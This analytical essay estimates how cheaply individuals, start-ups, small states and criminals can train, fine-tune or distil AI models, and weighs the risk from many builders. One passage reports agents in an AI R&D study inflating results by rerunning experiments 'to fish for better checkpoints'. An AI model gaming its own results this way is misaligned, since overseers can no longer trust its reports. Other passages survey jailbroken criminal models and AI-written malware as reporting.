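Training frontier models became more expensive even as the cost of training GPT-2 fell. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the compute for GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and they report a cost of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. That is a 22-fold increase in three years, or 2.8-fold a year. With Cottier's estimate of $12 million for GPT-3's final run, the increase is closer to twofold a year.

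A separate calculation supports the higher rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a trend in which the compute used for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, spending has to grow by 4.1 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.9-fold. Starting from $100 million in 2023, that gives roughly $840 million in 2025, which fits the "hundreds of millions" in the *International AI Safety Report*.

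The follower stayed a constant number of years behind in the simple version of the formula because budgets were fixed, but the delay grows if the leader's budget grows. Suppose the cost of a fixed result halves every six months. A follower with $1 million can match a $100 million model after 3.3 years. If the leader spends $290 million on a new model a year later, the follower needs 4.1 years to match that one. Each further year of growth at this rate adds about nine months to the delay.

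The follower still reaches every level eventually. Rising frontier budgets don't affect the cost of matching an earlier level, so GPT-2 costs $73 to train however much OpenAI spends on its next model. They do lengthen the follower's delay in matching the frontier, but spending cannot grow this fast forever, and the delay should stop growing once spending levels off.

Some followers are much faster than the calculation suggests, as DeepSeek was with R1, but it had a large cluster and experienced researchers.

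### Improvements that pay off only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues doubt that each improvement in methods has helped everyone by the same factor. They tried to reproduce the estimate by Ho and colleagues, which implies a 22,000-fold saving in compute between 2012 and 2023, but at small scale they could account for a saving of less than 100-fold.

The researchers began with a small transformer and removed modern components one at a time, measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them together with the gain from switching to the transformer predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over the LSTM, an older design, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold.

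Then they trained both designs at a range of sizes. A language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, roughly follows

L = E + a × C^(−α),

where C is training compute and E is the error that remains however large the model is. The numbers a and α depend on the method. If an old method has the exponent α₁ and a new one has α₂, setting the two losses equal shows how many times less compute the new method needs:

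saving = k × C^(1 − α₁/α₂).

Here k is a constant and C is the compute the old method would have used. When the exponents are equal, the saving is the same at every size. When the new method's exponent is larger, the saving grows with C.

Switching from the LSTM to the transformer raised the exponent, while the transformer's newer components left it almost unchanged. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at a weaker level of performance to 29-fold at a stronger one. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the training compute of a notable model in 2023, the advantage was 352-fold. The largest runs of that year used far more compute. A further 3.7-fold saving came from DeepMind's 2022 finding that developers should increase the amount of training text as fast as the size of the model. The switch to the transformer and this change in scaling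 together account for 88% of the saving that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

For small builders, by contrast, better methods may have reduced the compute needed at 10^16 FLOP only about 20-fold over a decade in which hardware improved about 32-fold. This would help explain why the cost of training GPT-2 fell more slowly than the standard rates predict.

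It also makes the 3.3 years for a $100 million result look optimistic. As the required run gets smaller, each new improvement of this kind saves less. The switch to the transformer has also already happened, so a builder who already uses one cannot count on the old rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the newest designs appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

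However, this is a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, while 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is enough to train one with billions. Varying the difference between the exponents by 25% altered the exact multiples a lot, though the two big changes still accounted for most of the saving. LSTMs might also have done better with more careful tuning, which hardly anyone has tried at scale. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity for useless text. If so, one of the biggest sources of progress favours small builders.

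There is also the question of why progress took this form. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the finding with an extreme case,

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. With T = 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it from 10 to 100 does nothing. A developer with T = 100 benefits from the whole increase. The paper then points out that researchers may have found methods for large scale because their employers were scaling up. In that case, methods that work well on little compute may exist without anybody having looked very hard. Byrnes's scenario of a superintelligence trained on a gaming card needs something like this to be true.

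### Whether small budgets catch up anyway

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) reaches a conclusion that sounds like the opposite, although all three also worked on the experiments with LSTMs. It argues that returns to compute diminish so strongly that even a company whose budget grows exponentially faster than everyone else's will eventually have little advantage over those building "meek" models, which have a limited training budget.

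The formula for loss shows why. A leader with unlimited compute would reach a loss of E, while a follower with effective compute C would reach E + a × C^(−α). The leader's lead in loss can therefore never exceed a × C^(−α), which shrinks as cheaper hardware and better methods increase C.

The largest possible gap shrinks slowly, though. To halve it, the follower's effective compute has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/α). Published estimates of α include 0.154 and 0.093, which give factors of about 90 and 1,700. At fourfold growth a year, that takes between three and five and a half years. Methods that help only at large scale do not necessarily overturn the argument. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, which develops the argument further, holds that including such methods would not change its results.

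A small difference in loss may not mean a small difference in what models can do. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson offer test results and theoretical reasons for thinking that loss captures important capabilities, but long tasks are a problem for this view because small differences in error rates compound. Suppose the follower's model makes a mistake in 1% of steps and the leader's in 0.5%. If a task has 100 steps and every one has to be right, the follower succeeds 37% of the time and the leader 61%. With 500 steps, the follower succeeds less than 1% of the time and the leader 8%. The leader's advantage can therefore persist on the hardest work even while the difference per step shrinks.

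For misuse, the follower's absolute level may matter more than the gap, although the leader's better model might help with defence.

### The acceleration of 2026

OpenAI's progress in reducing loss recently sped up, although diminishing returns should slow such progress at the frontier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026, gives the company's record of log-perplexity, another name for loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the faster rate means that the models give the correct next token about 17% more probability each year, compared with 2% before.

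The simplest explanation may be that OpenAI was making up for a delay, in which case the fast rate is temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and that once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of research at once and use the computing power that had accumulated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this account.

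The measurements also have weaknesses. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which could distort comparisons with older models, and it admits that the test sample was small. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. GPT-5.2 was far more useful than GPT-4 despite a similar score.

Even a temporary jump makes it harder for a small actor to keep up. If the jump came from bigger training runs, the small actor cannot afford them. If it came from better methods, the small actor first has to find out what they are, and published scores are of limited help because they show only how much improvement is possible.

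Outsiders do not know how fast private methods are improving. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) mentions rumours that efficiency at AI companies is improving tenfold a year. Davidson guesses that a company calculates such a figure by estimating how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model. If so, part of the apparent gain comes from the new run being larger. He expects that part to be small, because a company's runs do not grow much between measurements.

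The leaders' secrets may be less useful to a follower with a thousandth of the compute. In Davidson's invented example, a new design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 at 10^20, so a small builder who obtained the secret would gain almost nothing. Secrecy matters more for a rival with a large cluster. If the rumours are right and public methods still improve 2.8-fold a year, the leaders' methods pull ahead by another factor of about 3.6 every year until somebody publishes, leaks or rediscovers them.

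## What individuals, groups and small states can build now

Anyone with a credit card can rent a few of the chips that AI companies use, so prices give a rough idea of what different actors could train. An H100 rents for about $3 an hour and does at most about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run gets 40% of that speed, a dollar buys

10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 ÷ 3 ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP.

| Spent on rented chips | Total FLOP | Comparable training run |
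|---|---|---|
| $100 | 5 × 10^19 | a model slightly better than GPT-2, with 2026 methods |
| $1 million | 5 × 10^23 | one and a half times GPT-3 (2020) |
| $20 million | 10^25 | about half of GPT-4 (2023) |
| $1 billion | 5 × 10^26 | Grok-3 (2025) |

These sums cover only the final training run. Experiments and failed attempts can bring the total to about four times as much, as Rethink Priorities estimated for GPT-3. But large customers negotiate lower prices, newer chips do more computation per dollar, and a million dollars spent with today's methods and data should produce a much better model than GPT-3.

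### A hobbyist

In October 2025 Karpathy published nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for training and running a small chatbot. According to Willison (2025), four hours on eight rented H100s, at a cost of about $100, produced a model that could hold an almost coherent conversation, and twelve hours produced one slightly better than GPT-2. Three months later, reaching GPT-2's level took three hours and $73. Mintlify, which hosts documentation for the project, puts the cost of that run at about $20 on spare machines that the cloud company may take back at any moment.

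A hobbyist with a gaming PC does not need to rent a GPU. An RTX 4090 is about a sixth as fast as an H100 at the 16-bit arithmetic used in training, so Karpathy's run would take about six days on the 4090.

It is much harder for one person to go further. Memory used to be one obstacle, because the weights of a large model do not fit on a single chip. Gwern's *‘AI hardware’ directory* lists a 2026 paper, *MegaTrain*, on training models with more than 100 billion weights on one GPU. But speed remains a problem. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and a common rule is to use at least 20 tokens per weight. For 100 billion weights that comes to

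6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP,

which would keep one H100 busy for about 95 years. A method like this is therefore more useful for adapting a large model than for making one.

#### Running a model at home

Hobbyists can run far better models than they can train. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single top gaming card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. That card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory. A model with 32 billion weights needs 64 gigabytes if each weight takes 16 bits, but only 16 gigabytes if the user rounds the weights to 4 bits, which usually reduces accuracy slightly.

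One example is a version of Qwen3 with about 30 billion weights, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in July 2025. It scored 53 on a widely used index of general ability, against 52 for OpenAI's o1, released less than eight months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it got 71% right. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 got 31%, and people generally believe it was dozens of times larger. But the best models had also improved, and GPT-5, released nine days after the Qwen3 model, scored 69 on the index.

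Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. A small model also has less room for obscure facts, which matters more to someone who wants specialised knowledge than to someone who wants fluent text or ordinary code.

#### Fine-tuning

A hobbyist can also change a downloaded model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a small set of new examples. The cheapest methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small number of added ones. In 2023, researchers at the University of Washington used one such method, QLoRA, to fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights on one professional GPU in 24 hours.

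Fine-tuning is cheap because someone else has already paid for pre-training. A few thousand examples can change a model's tone, format or willingness to answer. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests in much the same way, so further training can weaken those refusals. It is less clear how much new ability fine-tuning can add. Examples seem mostly to bring out what the model learned in pre-training, and teaching it a new field requires a lot of good text about that field.

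### A start-up or a university group

A funded company can train a useful model from scratch. Arcee AI, an American start-up with about 30 employees, released Trinity Large in January 2026. The model has 400 billion weights but uses only about 13 billion of them for each token, which reduces the computation needed. Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens, using 2,048 of Nvidia's newest GPUs for 33 days. By the rule of six operations per active weight per token, training took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or four times as much as GPT-3. Arcee says the whole effort, which produced several models, cost $20 million.

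Arcee's team of thirty was very small by industry standards, but another start-up, Prime Intellect, supplied the cluster, and a third company prepared the data. Arcee could buy this help because it had no need to hide what it was doing.

The leaders remain far out of reach for such a company. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. At that rate, it could do the computing used to train Trinity Large in about two hours.

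Few university groups have $20 million for one project. Some get time on public supercomputers, but most start from an open-weight model, and so do many companies. Prime Intellect, for example, made INTELLECT-3 by adapting a base model from Z.ai.

#### Distillation

The cheapest way to improve a downloaded model is often distillation from a stronger one. Good examples of long, careful reasoning are expensive to get from people, but a strong model can write them for the price of a subscription or an online query. The weaker model then learns to imitate them token by token.

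In January 2025, researchers from Stanford, the University of Washington and two other organisations used this method to make s1-32B. They collected 59,000 questions, chose 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written, and had one of Google's Gemini models work through them. Then they trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B on the results. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which is seven GPU-hours, or about $20. Training on all 59,000 took more than 50 times as long and gave hardly any improvement.

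Epoch AI has comparable scores for several models of this kind.

| Model | Released | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, the starting model | September 2024 | 47% |
| s1-32B, taught by Gemini | January 2025 | 59.6% |
| s1.1-32B, taught by DeepSeek R1 | February 2025 | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek's own distilled Qwen 32B | January 2025 | 62% |
| OpenAI's o1-mini, for comparison | September 2024 | 60% |

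So $20 of computing brought a free model level with a four-month-old commercial reasoning model, at least on this test. But the $20 was a very small part of the total cost. Alibaba had trained the free model on up to 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, over 100,000 times as much computing as the seven GPU-hours. Google had also paid to develop the teacher model.

Distillation can beat a method that takes much more computing power. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model with the same kind of reinforcement learning it had used for R1, and the model scored 55% on GPQA Diamond, seven points below the distilled version. DeepSeek concluded that small models improve more through distillation from a stronger model than through their own reinforcement learning, but that going beyond the current limits of AI would still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement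 learning.

Earlier experiments were less encouraging. In 2023 a group at Berkeley trained open models to imitate ChatGPT and found that human raters liked the answers. More careful tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but had improved little on tasks the training examples did not cover. Base models were weaker then, and it was hard to check whether an answer was good. Distilled reasoning models have done best in mathematics and programming, where people can check the answers.

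Large companies also distil models, sometimes without permission. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

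Both accusers compete with the companies they accused, and the counts are weak evidence of how much the Chinese models gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are few compared with the 800,000 examples it used to distill R1 into smaller models. Moonshot and MiniMax also had large clusters and strong base models of their own. A small group with 13 million exchanges would still have to pay for a lot of training to use them all.

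Distillation matters for premise 3, that knowledge spreads widely, because it gets around secrecy. A company can keep its training method secret, but as long as it sells access to the model, customers can collect examples of what the method achieves. They cannot do this with a model the company keeps for internal use.

#### Training over the internet

People without a data centre could also combine their chips over the internet. But the machines in a training run constantly have to exchange updates to the model's weights. Chips in a data centre do this through very fast cables, while a home connection uploads about 60 million bits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek V3 over such connections would take 5,000 years with the simplest method.

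Researchers have made training across separate groups of chips much faster by having the groups communicate less. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before sharing the combined change. Rounding the numbers in each message from the usual 32 bits to 8 or 4 cuts the data sent by a further factor of four or eight. Sending only the largest changes also helps, as does sending some results while the chips are still calculating others.

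Prime Intellect used DiLoCo and 8-bit messages to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens in 2024. The machines worked independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven minutes exchanging results. The run took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, a fifth of what GPT-3 needed. INTELLECT-1 scored about as well as an ordinary model trained at the same time with similar compute, so its quality seems to have suffered little from being trained this way.

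According to Epoch AI, the largest runs of this kind had reached about 6 × 10^23 FLOP by December 2025, about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier runs. Covenant AI was then training a model with 72 billion weights, which it finished in March 2026 after about 1.1 trillion tokens, or roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The scale of such projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and frontier training about fivefold. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in around five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will continue, mainly because so much hardware is hard to assemble. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, which simulated proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. In 100 days that adds up to

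2.4 × 10^18 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP,

or about one GPT-4. A network that attracted as much investment as Bitcoin, about $30 billion in equipment, could manage 3 × 10^27. Bitcoin pays its participants, however, and nobody has found an equally good way to pay people for helping to train a model.

Efficiency also falls as more groups join. Going from one group to eight wastes about a third of the compute, and Epoch AI estimates that with 10,000 groups a run would need six times as many operations for the same result. The news site Transformer interviewed the researcher Ege Erdil for *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* in March 2025. He thought it almost impossible to train a frontier model on ordinary computers, but more realistic to use several small data centres.

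Training a model over the internet would help a rogue group less than it might appear. The group would have to either recruit thousands of strangers, who could see what they were helping to train, or work in secret on machines it already controlled, and with enough of those it would hardly need the internet. The main effect may be on regulation that relies on monitoring large data centres, because participants don't need to own one.

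### A small or sanctioned state

The United Arab Emirates, with about ten million residents, shows what a small state can build when it has money and faces no serious obstacles to buying chips. In September 2023 its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open-weight models. The institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 GPUs rented from Amazon. Training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, 12 times as much as GPT-3.

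The institute fell behind despite its funding. In December 2024 it released Falcon3 10B, which scored 44% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. In Epoch AI's table, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B had scored 64% three months earlier, and Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 71% that month. Both models are 40 to 50% larger than Falcon3 10B, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it. The two companies may also have had better data and more experienced people.

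Other Emirati researchers saved work by building on an existing model. In September 2025 a state-backed university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model it made by further training Qwen2.5 32B, the Chinese model that s1 also started from. Three months later the university released K2-V2, a model with 70 billion weights that it trained from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens. That took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or a ninetieth of the compute used to train Grok-3.

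The UAE may soon have far more compute. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi that is to use five gigawatts of power, as much as several nuclear reactors produce. But its American chips need export licences from Washington, so the UAE can build close to the frontier only while the US government agrees.

North Korea has no such permission. Hyuk Kim, a researcher on nuclear proliferation, reviewed the country's published work on AI in a January 2024 article for the website 38 North. He found that it had set up an AI research institute in 2013 and that its scientists had published on checking whether people wore face masks, keeping nuclear reactors safe and using reinforcement learning in war games. Some had worked with colleagues in China. These are competent uses of public methods on a modest scale. Kim had to rely on what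 North Korea chose to publish or advertise, so the country could be doing more in secret.

The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, enough at the prices above to pay for a training run larger than Grok-3's. North Korea cannot simply spend that money on chips, because sanctions forbid sellers to deal with it. Kim worried that it might rent compute abroad instead.

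How many chips it would need depends on the target. DeepSeek V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, so 1,000 similar chips could repeat the run in

2,788,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 116 days.

A thousand chips fit in 125 servers, which a determined smuggler might well get across a border. A frontier training run would need a hundred thousand chips, which would be much harder to buy, move and power unnoticed. North Korea would also need engineers who can keep a large run going, a skill people mostly learn by practice, and it cannot recruit them openly.

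So far North Koreans seem to have gained most from other countries' models. Microsoft and OpenAI reported in 2024 that a North Korean hacking group had used OpenAI's models to research targets and draft deceptive emails. In August 2025 Anthropic described North Korean workers who used Claude to win and keep remote programming jobs at American companies under false identities. Many of them apparently could not have done the work without Claude.

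### Whether AI agents can replace experts

That last case suggests that small actors may no longer need their own experts. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, write most of the code at leading AI companies. If they can also run experiments and fix failing training runs, a group with chips but no engineers might build what once required a skilled team.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents used by the company's staff completed tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only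 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

The 79% is striking because watching a training run was the kind of work that kept Meta's engineers on call while they trained OPT-175B. However, spotting a problem is easier than knowing what to do about it. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better delegation could account for part of the rise. Experts are good at judging which tasks an agent can handle, so a novice would presumably do worse with the same agent.

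In a survey of 101 OpenAI staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their teammates to keep frontier agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But staff still complained about the agents' research judgment. The median researcher's agent use came to $2,400 a day at list prices, and for the heaviest-using tenth it was at least $23,000. A year at the median rate would cost more than half a million dollars, although someone copying known methods would probably need much less.

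The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and thought AI assistance explained most of the increase. Anthropic is a large company with plenty of experts, so these figures suggest that agents also help the leaders a great deal.

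#### Engineering without research judgment

Two experiments run outside the companies separate engineering from research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each of the main questions from two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPUs for experiments and full internet access. The papers' human authors then reviewed what it wrote.

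The agents did all the engineering without human help, and they proposed directions similar to those the human authors had taken. Then they tested their ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours. When automatic reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats and carried on. They finished with time to spare and more than half of the model budget unspent. The reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

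The study was small, covering only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Its result applies mostly to new research, though, and copying an existing model mainly takes engineering. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the same team, notes that agents have made quick progress on tasks where a number shows whether a change has worked. One such task is making a small model train faster, and Kirgis and colleagues list a 2026 experiment in which agents beat the human record.

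In a harder test, Owen and Bye (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026) asked agents to invent a post-training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the paper describing that method, and each got 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $9,000. At equal training time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, seemingly by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

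Both agents also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 described this in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". An experienced researcher would probably catch this, but a group that used agents because it had no experienced researchers might not.

Owen and Bye's results for agents that already had the knowledge are the most relevant to premise 4, that small actors can turn knowledge into working systems. They gave Fable 5 the full text of the paper, and it still did not match the published result. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, appeared to have memorised the paper in training. Astra came closest with a partial version of the method, while Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave up after several bad experiments. These were only a handful of attempts at one method, and Owen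 and Bye stress that recent models do much better than those of a year ago. Still, in late 2026 an agent given a paper could not be relied on to reproduce the result.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

Even with perfect AI agents, a group would still have to pay for chips. Rethink Priorities estimated that compute for a project like GPT-3 cost 16 times as much as salaries, so replacing the whole staff for free would have saved about 6%. Agents would help more by supplying skills that are too scarce to hire. They would therefore be most useful to an actor with money but few experts, such as a sanctioned state, and less useful to a hobbyist with neither money nor chips. A rogue actor might also have to use an open-weight agent, some months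 behind the best, because companies that run closed agents can monitor how customers use them.

Agents change little about who can build human-level AI unless they can find the missing idea. If Byrnes is right that testing the idea takes only a gaming graphics card, an agent that is good at research could be dangerous in almost anyone's hands. The agents in these two experiments were poor at that kind of research.

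### What criminals and extremists have built

Some criminal groups could afford to train a model. In 2024 one victim paid a ransomware gang called Dark Angels $75 million, enough to rent more computing power than was used to train GPT-4. The gang would still have had to hire skilled engineers, keep them quiet and rent thousands of chips for weeks without arousing suspicion. It would have had little reason to try, because it could download better models for free than any it could have made.

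Most of the AI models that criminals have sold as their own have turned out to be somebody else's. WormGPT, which appeared on a hacking forum in mid-2023, wrote convincing emails for fraud. Its seller said he had used data about malware to adapt GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights that EleutherAI had released two years before. Nobody independently confirmed this, and he closed the service within months. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer products sold under the same name. One ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The sellers had given both models instructions to ignore their usual rules.

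The clearest documented case of criminals building models is the fine-tuning of open image generators to produce child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, reported in 2023 that offenders were fine-tuning these generators on pictures of real victims and sharing the resulting files with one another. No company would provide such a model, but the offenders needed neither a large budget nor unusual skill to make one.

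Public reports contain little about extremist groups building their own models. These groups have used ordinary tools to produce and translate propaganda. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning and is not an extremist, showed in 2022 that they could do more. He fine-tuned GPT-J on over three years of posts from 4chan's politics board and let it post there through automated accounts. Over 1,000 people downloaded the model before the site hosting it blocked access.

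Malware is different because criminals can use AI to build it without altering any model. In 2025 Anthropic found a man selling ransomware for $400 to $1,200 who seemed unable to write the difficult parts without Claude. In January 2026 the security company Check Point described VoidLink, malware for cloud servers that had grown to about 88,000 lines of code. Check Point concluded that one developer had probably directed an AI agent to write most of it and had a working version in about a week. The developer already seemed to know the subject well, so the agent mainly saved labour.

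Some malware also queries a model while running. Ukraine's computer emergency team reported in July 2025 that hackers it linked to Russian military intelligence had used a program that prompted a Qwen model, hosted online, to write its commands. A month later the security company ESET announced the first ransomware to use a model in this way, running OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. The ransomware turned out to be an experiment by researchers at New York University.

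Such reports cover only what somebody has noticed. A model fine-tuned on a private computer may never be discovered, so there are probably more such models than the public cases suggest. Training a large language model from scratch is harder to hide because it takes thousands of chips running for weeks, and no public investigation appears to have found a criminal or extremist group doing it.

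## How the number of possible builders changes the risk

Cheaper training and downloadable models both increase the number of possible builders. Premise 5 is that more builders means more danger. Every builder is another chance for something to go wrong, but how much the danger grows depends on how likely a single builder is to cause a catastrophe, and nobody has measured that.

### From rare materials to knowledge alone

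*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in *Wired*, gives the best-known early version of the premise. Joy wrote that nuclear weapons had required closely guarded information and raw materials that hardly anyone could get, and that biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large-scale work. He expected that people would need only knowledge to use genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, without large plants or rare materials, so he warned of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

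Joy thought self-replication would make this much worse. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered organism or a tiny robot could copy itself, so a small group would not have to produce many. He had in mind people like Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people in a 17-year bombing campaign and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought it lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

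AI only partly fits this description, because training a frontier model still requires a large facility, which Joy expected the new technologies not to need.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a half-joking version of the same worry in a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Under his "Moore's Law of Mad Science," the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. His serious point was that faster computers let people build an AI with less understanding of the theory, but don't help them make it safe.

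If the IQ required to destroy the world fell steadily, the number of people able to do it would grow very quickly. IQ scores roughly follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about one person in 32,000 scores 160 or more, and one in 740 scores 145 or more. Under Yudkowsky's law, the required IQ would take 22.5 years to fall from 160 to 145, which would multiply the number of capable people by about 43.

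No data supports the law, however. *open problems in the law of mad science*, an online forum post, treats the law as serious but vague. Its guess is that economic growth mostly determines the size and timing of each drop. If so, lifting people out of poverty would also bring the danger closer. Intelligence is also only one obstacle, alongside chips and money.

#### The vulnerable world hypothesis

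Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that the urn contains at least one black ball, meaning that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as destruction at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

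The kind of black ball that matters for premise 5 puts mass destruction within reach of individuals or small groups. In Bostrom's main example, people discover they can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Most people would never do it, but he thinks a few in any large population would, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. He calls people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

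How easy a technology must be to use before it threatens civilisation depends on how much damage each use does. Suppose five semi-skilled people need a year to make one small nuclear bomb. Bostrom thinks civilisation might well survive that, because most cities would escape. If the same five people could make a pathogen that kills billions in a year, he expects civilisation to last only a few years.

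Nick Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, as the economist Robin Hanson stresses in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Hanson adds that anyone who looks for new benefits of stronger government should look for new drawbacks too.

Bergal applied the idea to AI in 2020. In her scenario, very many people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build it safely. This could happen if unsafe AGI is a straightforward extension of existing methods, while safe AGI needs something new. She also thought that some actors might resort to extortion to get secrets from researchers. In a related scenario, somebody builds safe AGI first, but it cannot protect people against the unsafe systems that others build soon afterwards. A careful leader would then have to be able to defend everyone as well as finish first.

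### The probability of at least one catastrophe

Suppose n builders act independently and each has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year. One builder gets through the year without a catastrophe with probability 1 − p, and all of them do with probability (1 − p)^n. The yearly risk is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Each builder's yearly probability, p | 5 builders | 500 builders | 5,000 builders | 1 million builders |
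|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 39% | 99.3% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.5% | 4.9% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0005% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 63% |

While n × p is much less than 1, ten times as many builders means about ten times the risk. Once n × p passes 3, the risk is above 95% and more builders add little to it. Small yearly risks also add up. With 5,000 builders and p at one in a million, the risk is 0.5% a year but 39% over a century if nothing changes.

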